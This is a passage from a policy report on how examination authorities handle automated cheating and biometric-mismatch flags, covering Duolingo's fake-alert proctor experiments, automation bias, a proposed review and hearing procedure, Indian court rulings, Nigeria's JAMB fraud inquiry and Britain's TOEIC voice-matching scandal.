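| EU: GDPR | Yes, for decisions with significant effects | Before the decision; under an exception, possibly only afterwards | The examination board, or a supplier that is itself a controller |
| EU: AI Act | Not for each flag, but there is a right to an explanation | After the decision; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, later for some older systems | The examination board |
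| UK: *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Yes, if the decision was significant and solely automated | Usually afterwards; before it for biometric identification, unless an exception applies | The examination board |
| India: natural justice | No specific right, but normally a right to be heard | Before a penalty | The examination authority, through a High Court |
| China: personal information law and examination rules | Yes, by refusing a solely automated decision; officials must also establish violations | Before a penalty, with a review afterwards | The examination authority, then a higher authority |
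| Nigeria: Data Protection Act | Yes, for decisions with significant effects | Before the decision; under an exception, possibly only afterwards | The examination board, with a complaint to the data protection commission |

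## Making human review a real check

A law that requires a person to decide protects candidates only if that person notices when the software is wrong. In 2025, Duolingo tested this by sending made-up alerts to the proctors who review its online English test. At first, the proctors upheld about half of the alerts.

### The Duolingo experiments

Candidates sit the Duolingo test remotely, and a proctor reviews the recording afterwards. Software also analyses how each candidate types, including how long they hold down each key and pause between keys. It raises an alert if the rhythm suggests copy-typing, or typing out a text from elsewhere instead of composing one. Duolingo instructs its proctors to treat an alert as preliminary and to look for independent evidence in the recording.

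Belzak and colleagues, all of them Duolingo staff, ran two studies with 170 test sessions each. They chose sessions in which the software had raised no copy-typing alert and proctors had found no misconduct. They attached a fake alert to each one and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work. The proctors did not know about the experiment, and the candidates kept the scores they had already received.

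The first study ran for two weeks from 30 January 2025. At the time, the guidelines told proctors to look for irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. In March, Duolingo removed typing patterns from this list, added "presence of an external resource", and told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw no suspicious behaviour. Removing typing patterns was sensible because the software had raised the alert based on typing, so a proctor who cited odd typing was counting the same evidence twice. The second study tested the new guidelines in the second half of July.

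| Alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |

The figures for fake alerts are estimates for a typical proctor, from a model that accounts for differences in how strict proctors are. The odds of rejecting a fake alert rose from 1 to 1 under the old guidelines to about 2.4 to 1 under the new ones.

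"Genuine" means only that the software raised the alert itself. Nobody established whether those candidates had cheated, so the rise from 9% to 13% in the share of genuine alerts rejected could mean that proctors cleared more innocent people, let more cheats go, or both. Belzak and colleagues treat it as a trade-off between accusing innocent people and missing cheats, but their figures also fit a case in which proctors cleared only innocent people. Suppose 18% of the genuine alerts were false, and proctors rejected these as often as they rejected the fakes but never rejected a correct alert. They would then have rejected 9% of genuine alerts under the old guidelines and 13% under the new ones, matching the observed rates. The revision may therefore have let few extra cheats go, or none.

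The two studies used sessions five months apart, and the test's design changed in between, so the new guidelines may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers also left out sessions sent for a second review as borderline or complex. The fake alerts were probably easier to reject than real false alarms, since a candidate who sets off a real alert has at least typed in an unusual way.

### Differences by nationality

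Belzak and colleagues compared three groups of candidates. "Western" here means American, Canadian and French.

| Candidates | Fake alerts rejected, original guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, revised guidelines | Candidates in the first and second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 68% | 87% | 25 and 30 |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% | 28 and 17 |
| Indian | 40% | 58% | 15 and 19 |

In the first study, proctors upheld 82% of the fake alerts against Chinese candidates and 32% of those against Western candidates. All of these sessions were clean and had the same kind of alert. About 70% of the proctors came from the Americas and Europe and 13% from Asia, so unfamiliarity with Chinese candidates may have played a part.

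The improvement for Chinese candidates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .001), but the increases for Western (p = .104) and Indian (p = .303) candidates might be. The paper's discussion section calls the Western increase significant, which contradicts its results. In the second study, the gap with Western candidates was statistically significant for Indian candidates but not for Chinese candidates. With only 17 Chinese candidates, this is weak evidence that the Chinese gap had closed.

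### What review does to the flags

In the earlier example of 100,000 candidates, the software raised 900 correct flags and 990 false ones. The table applies Duolingo's rejection rates to those flags.

| | Before review | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags upheld | 990 | 495 | 287 |
| Correct flags upheld | 900 | 819 | 783 |
| Share of upheld flags that are correct, if 1% cheat | 48% | 62% | 73% |
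| The same share, if 0.1% cheat | 8% | 14% | 21% |

Under the revised guidelines, review would clear 703 innocent candidates and let 117 cheats go. That is a large benefit, but more than a quarter of the candidates whose flags the reviewers upheld would still be innocent. If only 0.1% of candidates cheated, that share would be nearly four in five.

Reviewers uphold 87% of correct flags and 29% of false ones, so a decision to uphold multiplies the odds of guilt by three. In the same example, the original flag multiplied them by 90. Such a review is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself, and an authority that wanted to be 91% sure before imposing a penalty would need more evidence.

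These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that proctors reject 13% of correct alerts, and nobody knows the true rate. At these rates, reviewers would reject 43% of all the flags in the example, whereas Duolingo's proctors rejected 13% of the alerts its software actually raised. Either Duolingo's software is right far more often than the software in the example, or its proctors reject real false alarms less often than fake ones. In the second case, the figure of 287 is too low. If half of the alerts Duolingo's software raised were false, for instance, the proctors rejected at most about a quarter of the false ones. An exam hall would produce different figures again, because its reviewers would be judging a turned head or a hidden hand rather than copy-typing at a keyboard.

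### Why reviewers agree with software

The proctors who upheld fake alerts may have trusted the software too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The Duolingo studies cannot prove this, because they did not show proctors the same sessions without an alert. But proctors had already found nothing wrong in those sessions, so the alert is the most likely reason for the change in judgment.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures do not carry over to hospital practice,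 but they show that wrong suggestions can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy.

People defer more when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for behaviour flags, because a reviewer can confirm a phone on the desk in seconds, but a recording may never show whether a candidate who glanced left saw an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected erroneous AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. A form that takes one click to uphold a flag but requires a written justification to dismiss it therefore encourages reviewers to uphold it.

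Explanations from the software do not reliably keep reviewers from relying on it too much. *AI Watchdog* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the output took less effort than doing the task unaided. With a label such as "looking around, 87%", the reviewer still has to do all the checking. A link to the four seconds of video that triggered the flag would probably be more useful.

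Automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks that gave them little reason to take care. The evidence of bias was much weaker for experts doing work that resembled their own, and all four studies that found no bias tested such experts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the general public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy.

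An examination authority's own trained staff may not perform like the experts. Duolingo's trained proctors, doing their ordinary job, upheld between 29% and 50% of false alerts.

### When the organisation prefers agreement

Reviewers may also agree with software because their employer makes disagreement difficult. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, collected several cases in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated welfare debts, but their targets were based on the number of debt notices they issued, and many notices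 went out without a proper check.

An examination authority could unintentionally create the same pressure. It wants cases closed before results day, and after a scandal it may want to announce that it has caught many cheats.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that most of the research contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. People often reject an algorithm's good advice and accept its bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged a face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Green worries more that promising human oversight makes faulty software look safe to buy and leaves a junior official to take the blame when it fails.

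A variation on the Duolingo example shows how this could happen. Suppose an authority trusts its reviewers so much that it lowers the threshold, and the software flags 4% of honest candidates instead of 1%. The software would raise 3,960 false flags, and reviewers who rejected 71% of them would still uphold 1,148, more than the 990 it would have raised at the original threshold with no review.

Under Green's proposal, which does not leave decisions to the software, a public body would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the system, and submit that evidence to public review. For an examination authority, this would mean running something like Duolingo's experiment in advance, on recordings from its own halls.

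### A procedure for reviewing flags

An authority could use the following eight steps. The evidence for some is fairly good, while others rest on judgement.

1. **Evidence before score.** The reviewer watches the clip, with a minute or so on either side, and writes down what they see before learning what the software detected or how high it scored. AI Watchdog's survey found that making people commit to a judgement first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three measures of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, so the support is mixed. The authority should hide the candidate's background too. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to compare a suspect's face with three others.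 Random confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked to them but not whom they picked. Random stories about a criminal past did affect whom they picked. In an examination, a previous accusation or a centre's bad reputation could have the same effect.

2. **Independent corroboration.** The reviewer upholds a flag only if something other than the flagged signal supports it. This step has the most direct evidence, since it was the main purpose of Duolingo's revision, although that was a comparison of two periods and not a randomised trial. Seeing the candidate turn their head does not corroborate a flag for head-turning. A visible note would, and so would a run of wrong answers shared with the neighbour they turned towards.

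3. **A second reviewer.** Another person judges every flag that the first reviewer upheld, without knowing the first decision, and the flag falls if they disagree. EDPS recommends such independent parallel judgements as a way to limit the influence of the first opinion. In the worked example, two reviewers with unrelated errors would uphold 83 false flags and 681 correct ones, so 89% of the upheld flags would be correct. Real reviewers watch the same video and share many of the same prejudices, so the true benefit would be smaller, and nobody appears to have measured it for examinations. ExamSoft told US senators that a second person reviewed discrepancies in its proctors' findings, according to EFF, yet California's bar upheld very few of the flags it received. Duolingo has two proctors review only about 10% of its tests, according to a second-hand account by TOEFL Resources.

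4. **Planted test cases.** The authority mixes fake flags on clean recordings, and staged recordings of actors cheating, into each reviewer's queue. The staged cases would supply what Duolingo lacked, a known answer for the guilty. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. There is good evidence that planted cases can measure reviewers. It is a reasonable guess that they also keep examination reviewers alert. The measurement takes patience: if a reviewer rejects 71% of fake flags, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points after 20 cases and 9 after 100. Planted flags must never touch a result that the authority has yet to release.

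5. **Workload limits.** People match faces less accurately when they are short of time or have been at it for long, so some limit is well founded. The right number of minutes is a matter of judgement. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. An authority can set a cautious limit, compare planted-case results early and late in a shift, and adjust it. It should not set targets for the number of flags a reviewer closes.

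6. **Audits by group.** The authority compares how often reviewers uphold planted flags against candidates of different sexes, skin tones, regions and languages, and against disabled candidates. The Duolingo figures are good evidence that such gaps exist, though not that audits close them. Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, propose a limit on the false alarm rate for each group when software detects test fraud, and an authority could apply the same idea to reviewers. It needs enough cases to do so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 71% against 58%, it would need about 210 planted flags per group, against the 15 to 30 candidates per group at Duolingo.

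7. **Authority to dismiss.** A reviewer can close a flag without a manager's approval, and dismisses it when the evidence is unclear. No experiment shows how much this helps, but the Polish and Australian cases show what can happen without it. The reviewers should also report to somebody other than the team that bought the software.

8. **Recorded reasons.** The reviewer writes down what they saw and why it did or did not amount to a violation. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log every decision that overrides the AI, with reasons. An authority should go further and demand the same for every flag upheld. If only dismissals need reasons, reviewers have to work harder to disagree than to agree. This rests on judgement, plus the finding that people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort.

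An authority also has to apply the same care to everyone. Another ICO text, *Meaningful human involvement*, describes a hiring manager who carefully weighs up a successful applicant's profile but rejects another applicant with a click because of a low automated score. Examination staff could easily do the same by investigating flags against the top-ranked candidates, whose families might sue, and clicking through the rest.

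### The case against human review

Some objections to human review are strong, and the best evidence for them comes from face matching. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with the decisions of a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Most people improved with the system's help, but on average they still did worse than the system alone, because they overruled correct decisions and missed wrong ones. In an earlier set of experiments, the system was right 97.6% of the time, while people who could see its answers were right 85% of the time.

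If an official at the gate only looks at the same two faces again, the review may well make matters worse. The official has to use something the software did not have, such as an identity document, a signature or the candidate's answers to questions about their exam application. A few of Carragher and colleagues' participants reached 100% accuracy with the system's help, so an authority could also test people who apply to be reviewers and hire the best. The finding on face matching does not extend to behaviour flags, where no comparable evidence shows that software judges cheating better than people do.

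Human reviewers also have biases of their own. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found that proctors tended to report fewer violations by candidates of nationalities similar to their own and more by others. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this bias than those based on human judgment alone, though the researchers want more evidence before relying on that finding. People also can't be trusted to correct a biased system. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI's advice as readily as a fair one's (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025).

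Automatic penalties apply the same rule to everybody, but that rule can still hurt some groups more, as happened when a webcam program lost track of darker faces. In the procedure above, a reviewer can dismiss a flag but cannot add one. For a given set of flags, review therefore cannot increase the number of innocent people penalised, though it may reduce it more for some groups than others. At the rates in Duolingo's first study, review would have spared 68% of wrongly flagged Western candidates and 18% of wrongly flagged Chinese ones. The Chinese candidates would have been better off than under automatic penalties, but would still have had good reason to complain about the difference.

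This argument fails if the authority lowers its threshold because it has reviewers, as in the example with 3,960 false flags. The authority should therefore set the threshold and measure the reviewers' performance together, and count how many innocent people the whole process penalises.

Speed is a more practical problem. *Argus* (2026), a study of a tool that looks for AI-written code in university assignments, describes a course with 7,769 submissions in one term, far more than staff could read in full. Its developers still rejected penalties based on the score alone as too serious, and used the score to decide which cases staff should read first. They add that a missed case harms only the student's own learning, but in an entrance examination a missed cheat takes somebody else's place, so an authority has more reason to pay for enough reviewers.

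The workload looks manageable. If 0.1% of 2 million candidates cheated, the software in the worked example would flag 21,780 people. Having two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every flag would take 7,260 hours in total. If 100 people each reviewed flags for four hours a day, they could finish in about 18 working days, roughly the time between the NEET paper of June 2026 and its results.

An authority that plants test flags may find that its reviewers uphold false ones almost as often as correct ones. Dropping the reviewers to save money and acting on the flags directly would not make the flags more accurate. Until the authority had better reviewers or better evidence, it could use the flags to decide where to send invigilators, but it would have no sound basis for penalising anyone because of them.

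## Cancelling a result: notice, evidence and a hearing

Even a careful reviewer sees only what the examination authority has on file. The candidate may know something the file leaves out, such as that a skin infection caused a failed fingerprint check, or that a clerk filed a stranger's recording under their name. The authority therefore has to tell the candidate what it suspects, show them the evidence and consider their answer before it penalises them for an upheld flag. Authorities in India and Britain have cut this stage short, and some of the people affected waited five years or more for a court to settle their case.

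### From an upheld flag to a penalty

Most of the following steps come from the general duty to hear people before penalising them. The time limits are suggestions.

1. The authority sends a specific notice. It names the rule, the time and the act, for example "holding a phone at 3.12 pm", and states the possible penalty.
2. It discloses the evidence. For a behaviour flag, this means the footage from several minutes before the incident to several minutes after it, with other candidates' faces blurred. For an identity flag, it means both samples, the match score, the threshold and the device's error codes. The candidate also gets the reviewers' notes and any report from the supplier.
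3. The candidate has time to answer, perhaps ten days, or less if they want a quicker decision. Candidates under 18 can bring a parent or an adviser. If no answer comes, the authority decides on the evidence and does not treat silence as a confession.
4. An independent panel decides. It excludes the supplier, the reviewers who upheld the flag and the unit whose job is to catch cheats.
5. The authority has to prove its case to a stated standard. On the balance of probabilities, it must show that the candidate more likely cheated than not. California's bar examiners required clear and convincing evidence, which seems more suitable for a ban of several years.
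6. The panel gives written reasons. It explains which evidence it accepted and why it rejected the candidate's explanation.
7. The candidate can appeal to people who took no part in the first decision, and they rule while there are still places to allot.
8. The authority withholds a result only for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days from results day. If the panel has not found against the candidate by then, the authority releases the result and can still cancel it later.

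Indian courts have ruled on several of these steps. Most of the cases concern recruitment examinations for public jobs, which use the same kind of fingerprint check as entrance tests.

### Rejections that Indian courts overturned

Vinod Kumar Meena applied in 2019 for an assistant's job at the Life Insurance Corporation of India (LIC), a state-owned insurer. LIC's contractor, Tata Consultancy Services, matched his fingerprint when he entered the main examination but could not match it when he left. He passed the examination, but in January 2020 his thumbprint failed another check, and he had to sign a declaration blaming a skin problem. The next month LIC rejected him, citing a report from the contractor.

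In *Vinod Kumar Meena Versus Life Insurance Corporation of India* (2025), Justice Subodh Abhyankar of the Madhya Pradesh High Court quashed the rejection. LIC had never shown Meena the report, filed it in court or even kept a copy. The judge held that this breached natural justice. LIC argued that Meena should have sued the contractor as well, but the judge said the contractor was only LIC's servant and LIC had to communicate the findings itself. An examination authority that leaves its evidence with a supplier would be in the same position.

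LIC also relied on a clause in the job advertisement that made the contractor's decision on a match "final and binding". The judge struck down the clause as unreasonable. He reasoned that a person does not lose their identity because a machine fails to recognise them, so he ordered LIC to check Meena's identity documents and then appoint him within four weeks, without back pay.

Documents alone would not have been enough in every case. A passport can prove Meena's identity but not that he sat the paper, since someone who had hired an impersonator would also have a genuine passport. The successful match at the entrance linked Meena to the examination, and LIC did not allege any fraud. Where there is no such match, an authority also has to compare the candidate with the photograph, signature and handwriting from the day of the examination.

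The Punjab and Haryana High Court's *Harjeet Singh vs State Of Haryana And Others* (2024) concerns a man who had a fungal infection on his fingers when he sat a teacher eligibility test in November 2019. Four or five officials let him in and took his fingerprints on paper. Over the following months, the school board called him five times for biometric verification, though it had no scan from the examination to compare with his fingerprints. It never compared the paper prints. It then cancelled his result for "failure in biometric".

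The judge called this reasoning "absolutely unsustainable". He ordered the board to release the result within a month and to pay Singh 100,000 rupees for wasting five years of his life, during which he could not apply for teaching posts. The officials at the gate had followed a sensible exception procedure, but it helped Singh little because nobody later looked at the evidence they had collected.

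### Cancellations after repeated mismatches

Courts have also ruled against candidates. In the Delhi High Court's *Hoshiyar Singh vs Union Of India & Ors* (2023), a recruit whose thumbprint had not matched between the written examination and the fitness test blamed a faulty machine. The judges had a machine brought to the courtroom, where his thumbprint failed to match several more times, and they upheld his rejection. This was a fair test of his explanation, but it could not have revealed whether the print recorded at the written examination was poor, because a poor print would fail to match on any machine.

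In August 2026 the same court decided ten petitions about people already working for the Delhi government, among them prison warders and stenographers. The lead case, *Director General of Prisons v. Rinku Kumar*, began with complaints of impersonation. According to Raw Law's *Delhi High Court Upholds Cancellation of DSSSB Appointments After Repeated Biometric Mismatches*, officials compared the employees' fingerprints and photographs with the recruitment records, and one warder failed five checks. In the seven prison cases, officials made the comparison three times, sent notices and considered the replies.

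An administrative tribunal had quashed the dismissals because the government had held no disciplinary inquiry. The High Court reversed this by separating the validity of the appointments from the employees' guilt. An employer can decide without a disciplinary inquiry whether the person in the job is the person who passed the examination, because that concerns the validity of the appointment. Punishing that person for arranging an impersonation would ordinarily require an inquiry, because that concerns guilt. The judges therefore cancelled the appointments but found nobody guilty, and left all the employees free to apply for other government jobs. They added that a single mismatch may need to be examined further.

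An examination authority could use the same distinction, cancelling a result when it cannot establish who sat the paper and imposing a ban only after proving that the candidate took part in a fraud. This protects candidates from being banned on thin evidence. But the candidate loses the place either way, and an authority might describe every cancellation as an identity matter to avoid a proper hearing. The reasoning also puts much of the burden on the employee, who has to establish their identity against records that the authority made and keeps.

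Repeated failures are weaker evidence than they appear if they share a cause. Raw Law reports one employee's scores as 0.0% for the fingerprint match and 92.71% for the photograph match. These scores fit at least two explanations. An impersonator who looked like the employee may have sat the paper, or staff may have stored a bad or misfiled fingerprint. A forensic examiner might be able to tell which is right by looking at the stored print, but scanning the same finger again would not help.

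### The benefit of the doubt in Ravi's case

Four months earlier, two other judges of the Delhi High Court had resolved a doubtful case in the candidate's favour. Ravi, who uses one name, received an offer of a clerical job at the Ministry of Defence in June 2020. The government cancelled it in September because it suspected that someone else had sat the first of his three examination papers. A forensic laboratory compared the admit card from that paper with samples he provided:

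- The signature on the card matched his.
- On the handwriting, a first report reached no conclusion, and a second found that he had not written it.
- The thumbprint was too smudged to compare.

The government cancelled Ravi's candidature again after the thumbprint report. In *Union of India & Ors. versus Ravi* (2026), the Delhi High Court dismissed the government's petition and gave Ravi the benefit of the doubt. The judges reasoned that the signature and the handwriting were on the same card, so the matching signature established who had been there.

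The judges called the signature "conclusive", which seems too strong. An impersonator would practise a signature but might not think to disguise a line of ordinary handwriting. Still, the judges were right to treat the smudged print as missing evidence rather than a mismatch, and the remaining evidence was mixed. They limited the ruling to the "peculiar facts" of the case.

### Results withheld during an investigation

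Sometimes an authority delays deciding whether to clear or penalise a candidate. When the Staff Selection Commission, which recruits for India's central government, published the results for constables and riflemen in December 2024, it withheld those of several candidates who had passed every stage but whose fingerprints or iris scans had not matched. It sent their data to the central forensic laboratory, which had still not produced a report months later.

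The Bombay High Court's Aurangabad bench ordered the commission to declare the results within four weeks, as described in Raw Law's *Bombay High Court Directs SSC and Union of India to Declare Results*. The bench followed a 30 June 2025 ruling by the court's Nagpur bench, after the government's lawyer conceded that the facts of the two cases were identical. The judges held that the rules did not allow the commission to withhold results indefinitely because of its own delays.

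The Bombay judges also held that the candidates were not to blame for the mismatch. The evidence did not establish this, because no forensic report had explained its cause. The judges' objection to the delay is more convincing and does not depend on what caused the mismatch. An investigation can also continue after a result is released. The Delhi ruling of 2026 let the government cancel provisional appointments after people had worked for years. The Bombay judges, however, told the commission to consider the candidates on merit, independently of the biometric issue, so it is unclear whether the commission could still have acted on an unfavourable report.

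Delay does more harm in an entrance examination because colleges allot their places within weeks. In 2026 the NTA withheld the NEET results of two candidates over allegations that they had received the leaked paper. Federal investigators had named them as witnesses. Bar and Bench's *NEET leak* reports that the Delhi High Court ordered the agency to declare their results and let them take part in counselling. The court observed that nobody had yet tested the allegations in accordance with law, and that a later remedy might not undo the harm.

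Letting suspected candidates compete for places can keep honest candidates out. If the authority later proves that a suspect cheated, the college may have to leave the place empty for a year or offer it to somebody who has already started elsewhere. The authority can reduce this risk by ruling before term starts, which also benefits the suspects.

### Why the rulings differ

| Case | Evidence of identity | Chance to answer | Outcome |
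|---|---|---|---|
| Meena, Madhya Pradesh High Court | Matched at entry, failed twice later | Never saw the contractor's report | Rejection quashed |
| Harjeet Singh, Punjab and Haryana High Court | No scan taken, paper prints never compared | Five appointments with nothing to compare | Result released, with costs |
| Constables, Bombay High Court | Mismatch, forensic report pending | Authority had not finished investigating | Results released |
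| Ravi, Delhi High Court | Signature matched, other evidence unclear or unfavourable | Several forensic comparisons | Government's petition dismissed |
| Hoshiyar Singh, Delhi High Court | Failed repeatedly, including in court | New test in front of the judges | Rejection upheld |
| Rinku Kumar and others, Delhi High Court | Repeated mismatches | In the prison cases, notices, replies and three checks | Appointments cancelled without a finding of guilt |

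The facts explain most of the differences. Candidates won when the authority had ignored evidence in their favour, kept its own evidence from them or failed to finish its investigation. They lost when the mismatch persisted after several checks and they had been given a chance to explain it. An authority could therefore satisfy all these courts by disclosing its report, repeating the check and looking for other kinds of evidence.

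Some of the disagreement is about principle. Justice Abhyankar held that an authority cannot reject a rightful claim only because a machine failed, for whatever reason, to recognise someone. The Delhi judges accepted that repeated failures could leave a person's identity unproven. If Meena's fingerprint had also failed at the entrance, the two courts might well have reached different decisions in his case.

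All the candidates who won their cases waited a long time. Ravi's case took more than five and a half years from the first cancellation. A court can correct an authority's rule for later candidates, but someone who needs a college place this summer has to get a decision from the authority's own appeal panel.

### Nigeria's 6,458 suspects

Nigeria's Joint Admissions and Matriculation Board (JAMB) withheld results on a far larger scale. About 1.96 million people sat its university entrance test in 2025. In August, three months after it published the overall scores, the board was investigating 6,458 candidates for what it called technology-driven fraud.

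JAMB appointed a special committee of 23 people to determine, among other duties, "the culpability or otherwise" of each suspect. Arise News' *JAMB Sets Up Special Committee To Probe 6,458 UTME Candidates* reports that the committee had three weeks. It included academics, the president of the national students' association, a representative of Microsoft Africa, the police and the domestic intelligence service. Another 141 cases, of ordinary malpractice, went to the board's disciplinary committee.

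The special committee recommended cancelling 6,319 results, or 98% of those it examined, according to BusinessDay. That is the exact sum of the three main types of fraud it reported:

| Type of fraud | Cases |
|---|---|
| "Finger blending" | 4,251 |
| Image morphing with AI | 190 |
| False claims of albinism | 1,878 |

Channels Television's *CBT Centres Culpable In UTME Tech Fraud Will Be Closed, Owners Jailed* reports 192 cases of morphing, in which one photograph blends two faces. The Guardian Nigeria's *AI-assisted image morphing, finger blending among 6,000 exam fraud cases* describes finger blending only as manipulating biometrics to get past the checks. Arise News also uses the term "finger pairing", which suggests that two people's prints went into one candidate's record. The false claims of albinism were attempts to exploit special arrangements for disabled candidates.

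A careful committee could also have reached a rate of 98%, because a record that contains two people's fingerprints is much stronger evidence than a turned head, and the board may have referred only its clearest cases. The timetable is more worrying, since three weeks for 6,458 people comes to about 300 a day, including weekends. If the 23 members had divided the files between them, each would have had about 19 to decide every working day. They could have read that many files, but they could not have heard that many people. The committee also had to review the board's policies and recommend reforms.

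Published accounts give few details of how it heard anyone. Its chairman, Jake Epelle, told Channels Television that in one session he had said to the police, "I want to see this person in jail." He also said that parents who threatened to sue began to beg once the questioning started. A chairman who calls for prison during an investigation does not look like an independent decision-maker. Some of those parents were no doubt guilty, but people may beg under police questioning whether or not they cheated. None of these accounts mentions individual notices, disclosure of the fingerprint records or a chance for each candidate to reply.

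A hearing would have mattered because the candidates may not have made the alterations themselves. Epelle blamed parents for 80% of the infractions, and also blamed test centres and schools. A blended fingerprint proves that someone tampered with the registration, and it justifies cancelling the result because the board cannot tell who sat the test. It does not show whether the teenage candidate knew about the tampering.

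The recommended penalties partly reflect this. Tyessi's *JAMB Panel Uncovers 4,251 Finger Blends, 190 AI Cheats In 2025 UTME* reports that the committee proposed counselling and supervised re-registration for offenders under 18. For the others, it proposed bans of one to three years and prosecution, along with a central register of sanctions open to universities and employers. An entry in the register could affect a person long after the ban ended, so it would need an end date and a way to correct mistakes.

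The board's registrar, Is-haq Oloyede, promised to carry out the recommendations within its powers and consult the education minister on the rest. There appears to be no public count of how many of the 6,319 results the board then cancelled, or of how many candidates challenged the decision.

The board's later practice is mixed. In March 2026 it summoned 94 candidates accused of paying for illicit help with registration or of using fake certificates. They were all to join a single online session at 10 am, using a passcode sent to their phones. TheNigeriaLawyer's *94 candidates invited over UTME registration malpractice* (2026) reports that the board would treat absence as "an admission of guilt". Even an eight-hour session would have given each candidate only about five minutes, and candidates who missed the text message or lost power could have been treated as admitting guilt.

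In May 2026 the board released 279 withheld results from that year's test, some because investigators had found no evidence linking the candidates to wrongdoing, according to News Times' *JAMB releases 279 withheld UTME results after malpractice review* (2026). The board cancelled other results on what it called clear evidence, according to News Central's *JAMB Releases 279 Previously Withheld UTME Results*, and continued to investigate the rest.

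The 2025 test also gave a good reason to listen to candidates. After widespread complaints about low scores, the board admitted that a technical fault in its own systems had affected 157 of its 887 centres. It arranged for about 380,000 people to sit the test again, far more than were involved in the fraud.

### Voice matching in Britain's English tests

Britain's TOEIC scandal, in which the government accused tens of thousands of foreign students of using impersonators in an English test, included a human check on every flag. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret film of stand-ins taking the speaking test at one centre. The American test provider, ETS, then searched its recordings for the same voice under more than one name. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives the results:

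| Stage | Tests |
|---|---|
| Taken in the UK and abroad, 2011 to 2014 | 66,471 |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 |
| Confirmed by two listeners | 33,735 |
| Doubted by the listeners | 24,729 |

Two trained listeners checked each flag independently, and a flag stood only if neither had any doubt. They rejected 42% of the software's matches. The best argument for this human check is that without it, the government would have treated nearly 25,000 more tests as proven fraud.

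But rejecting a flag seldom cleared the test taker. ETS classified tests using the pattern of results at each centre. Of the UK tests, it declared 33,663 "invalid", meaning it saw clear evidence of cheating, and 22,476 "questionable". It cleared only 2,222. People with a questionable result kept their visas for the time being, but had to take another test and attend an interview to extend them.

The Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results where it could confirm their identity, and wrote to tell them to leave the country immediately. By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left, including those the government deported, though some may have left for other reasons.

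#### Two expert opinions

For two years, the Home Office revoked visas without an expert opinion on the voice evidence. Five officials had visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none of them had any expertise in voice recognition.

In 2015, an expert commissioned by the National Union of Students suggested that the software might be wrong in up to 20% of cases and human listeners in up to 30%. An expert engaged by the Home Office in 2016 put the share of people wrongly accused well below 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in a trial with another ETS test, and reasoned that listeners strict enough to reject 42% of the matches would have removed most of the remaining errors. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were.

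The Home Office expert's argument is plausible but incomplete. If the software was right about 98% of its matches, the listeners must have rejected around 40% of the correct ones. They may have been that cautious, or the software may have been much worse on these recordings than in the trial, in which case the 2% figure is no guide. The share of flags that reviewers reject does not measure how many false ones they let through. ETS could have measured that by giving them recordings of known speakers, but it used neither a pilot nor a control group.

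#### Answering the accusation

Students could not easily challenge the evidence. ETS initially refused to release the recordings and later supplied short clips, without the original data on time and place. The National Audit Office heard from one student who had bank records showing that he was in London on the day the Home Office said he had taken the test in Leicester. He learned that proof of where he had been did not help him, because he could have sent a stand-in.

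Some students listened to their recording and found that the voice was not theirs. This would happen if someone else had taken the test for them, but also if ETS or the test centre had attached an innocent student's name to the wrong file.

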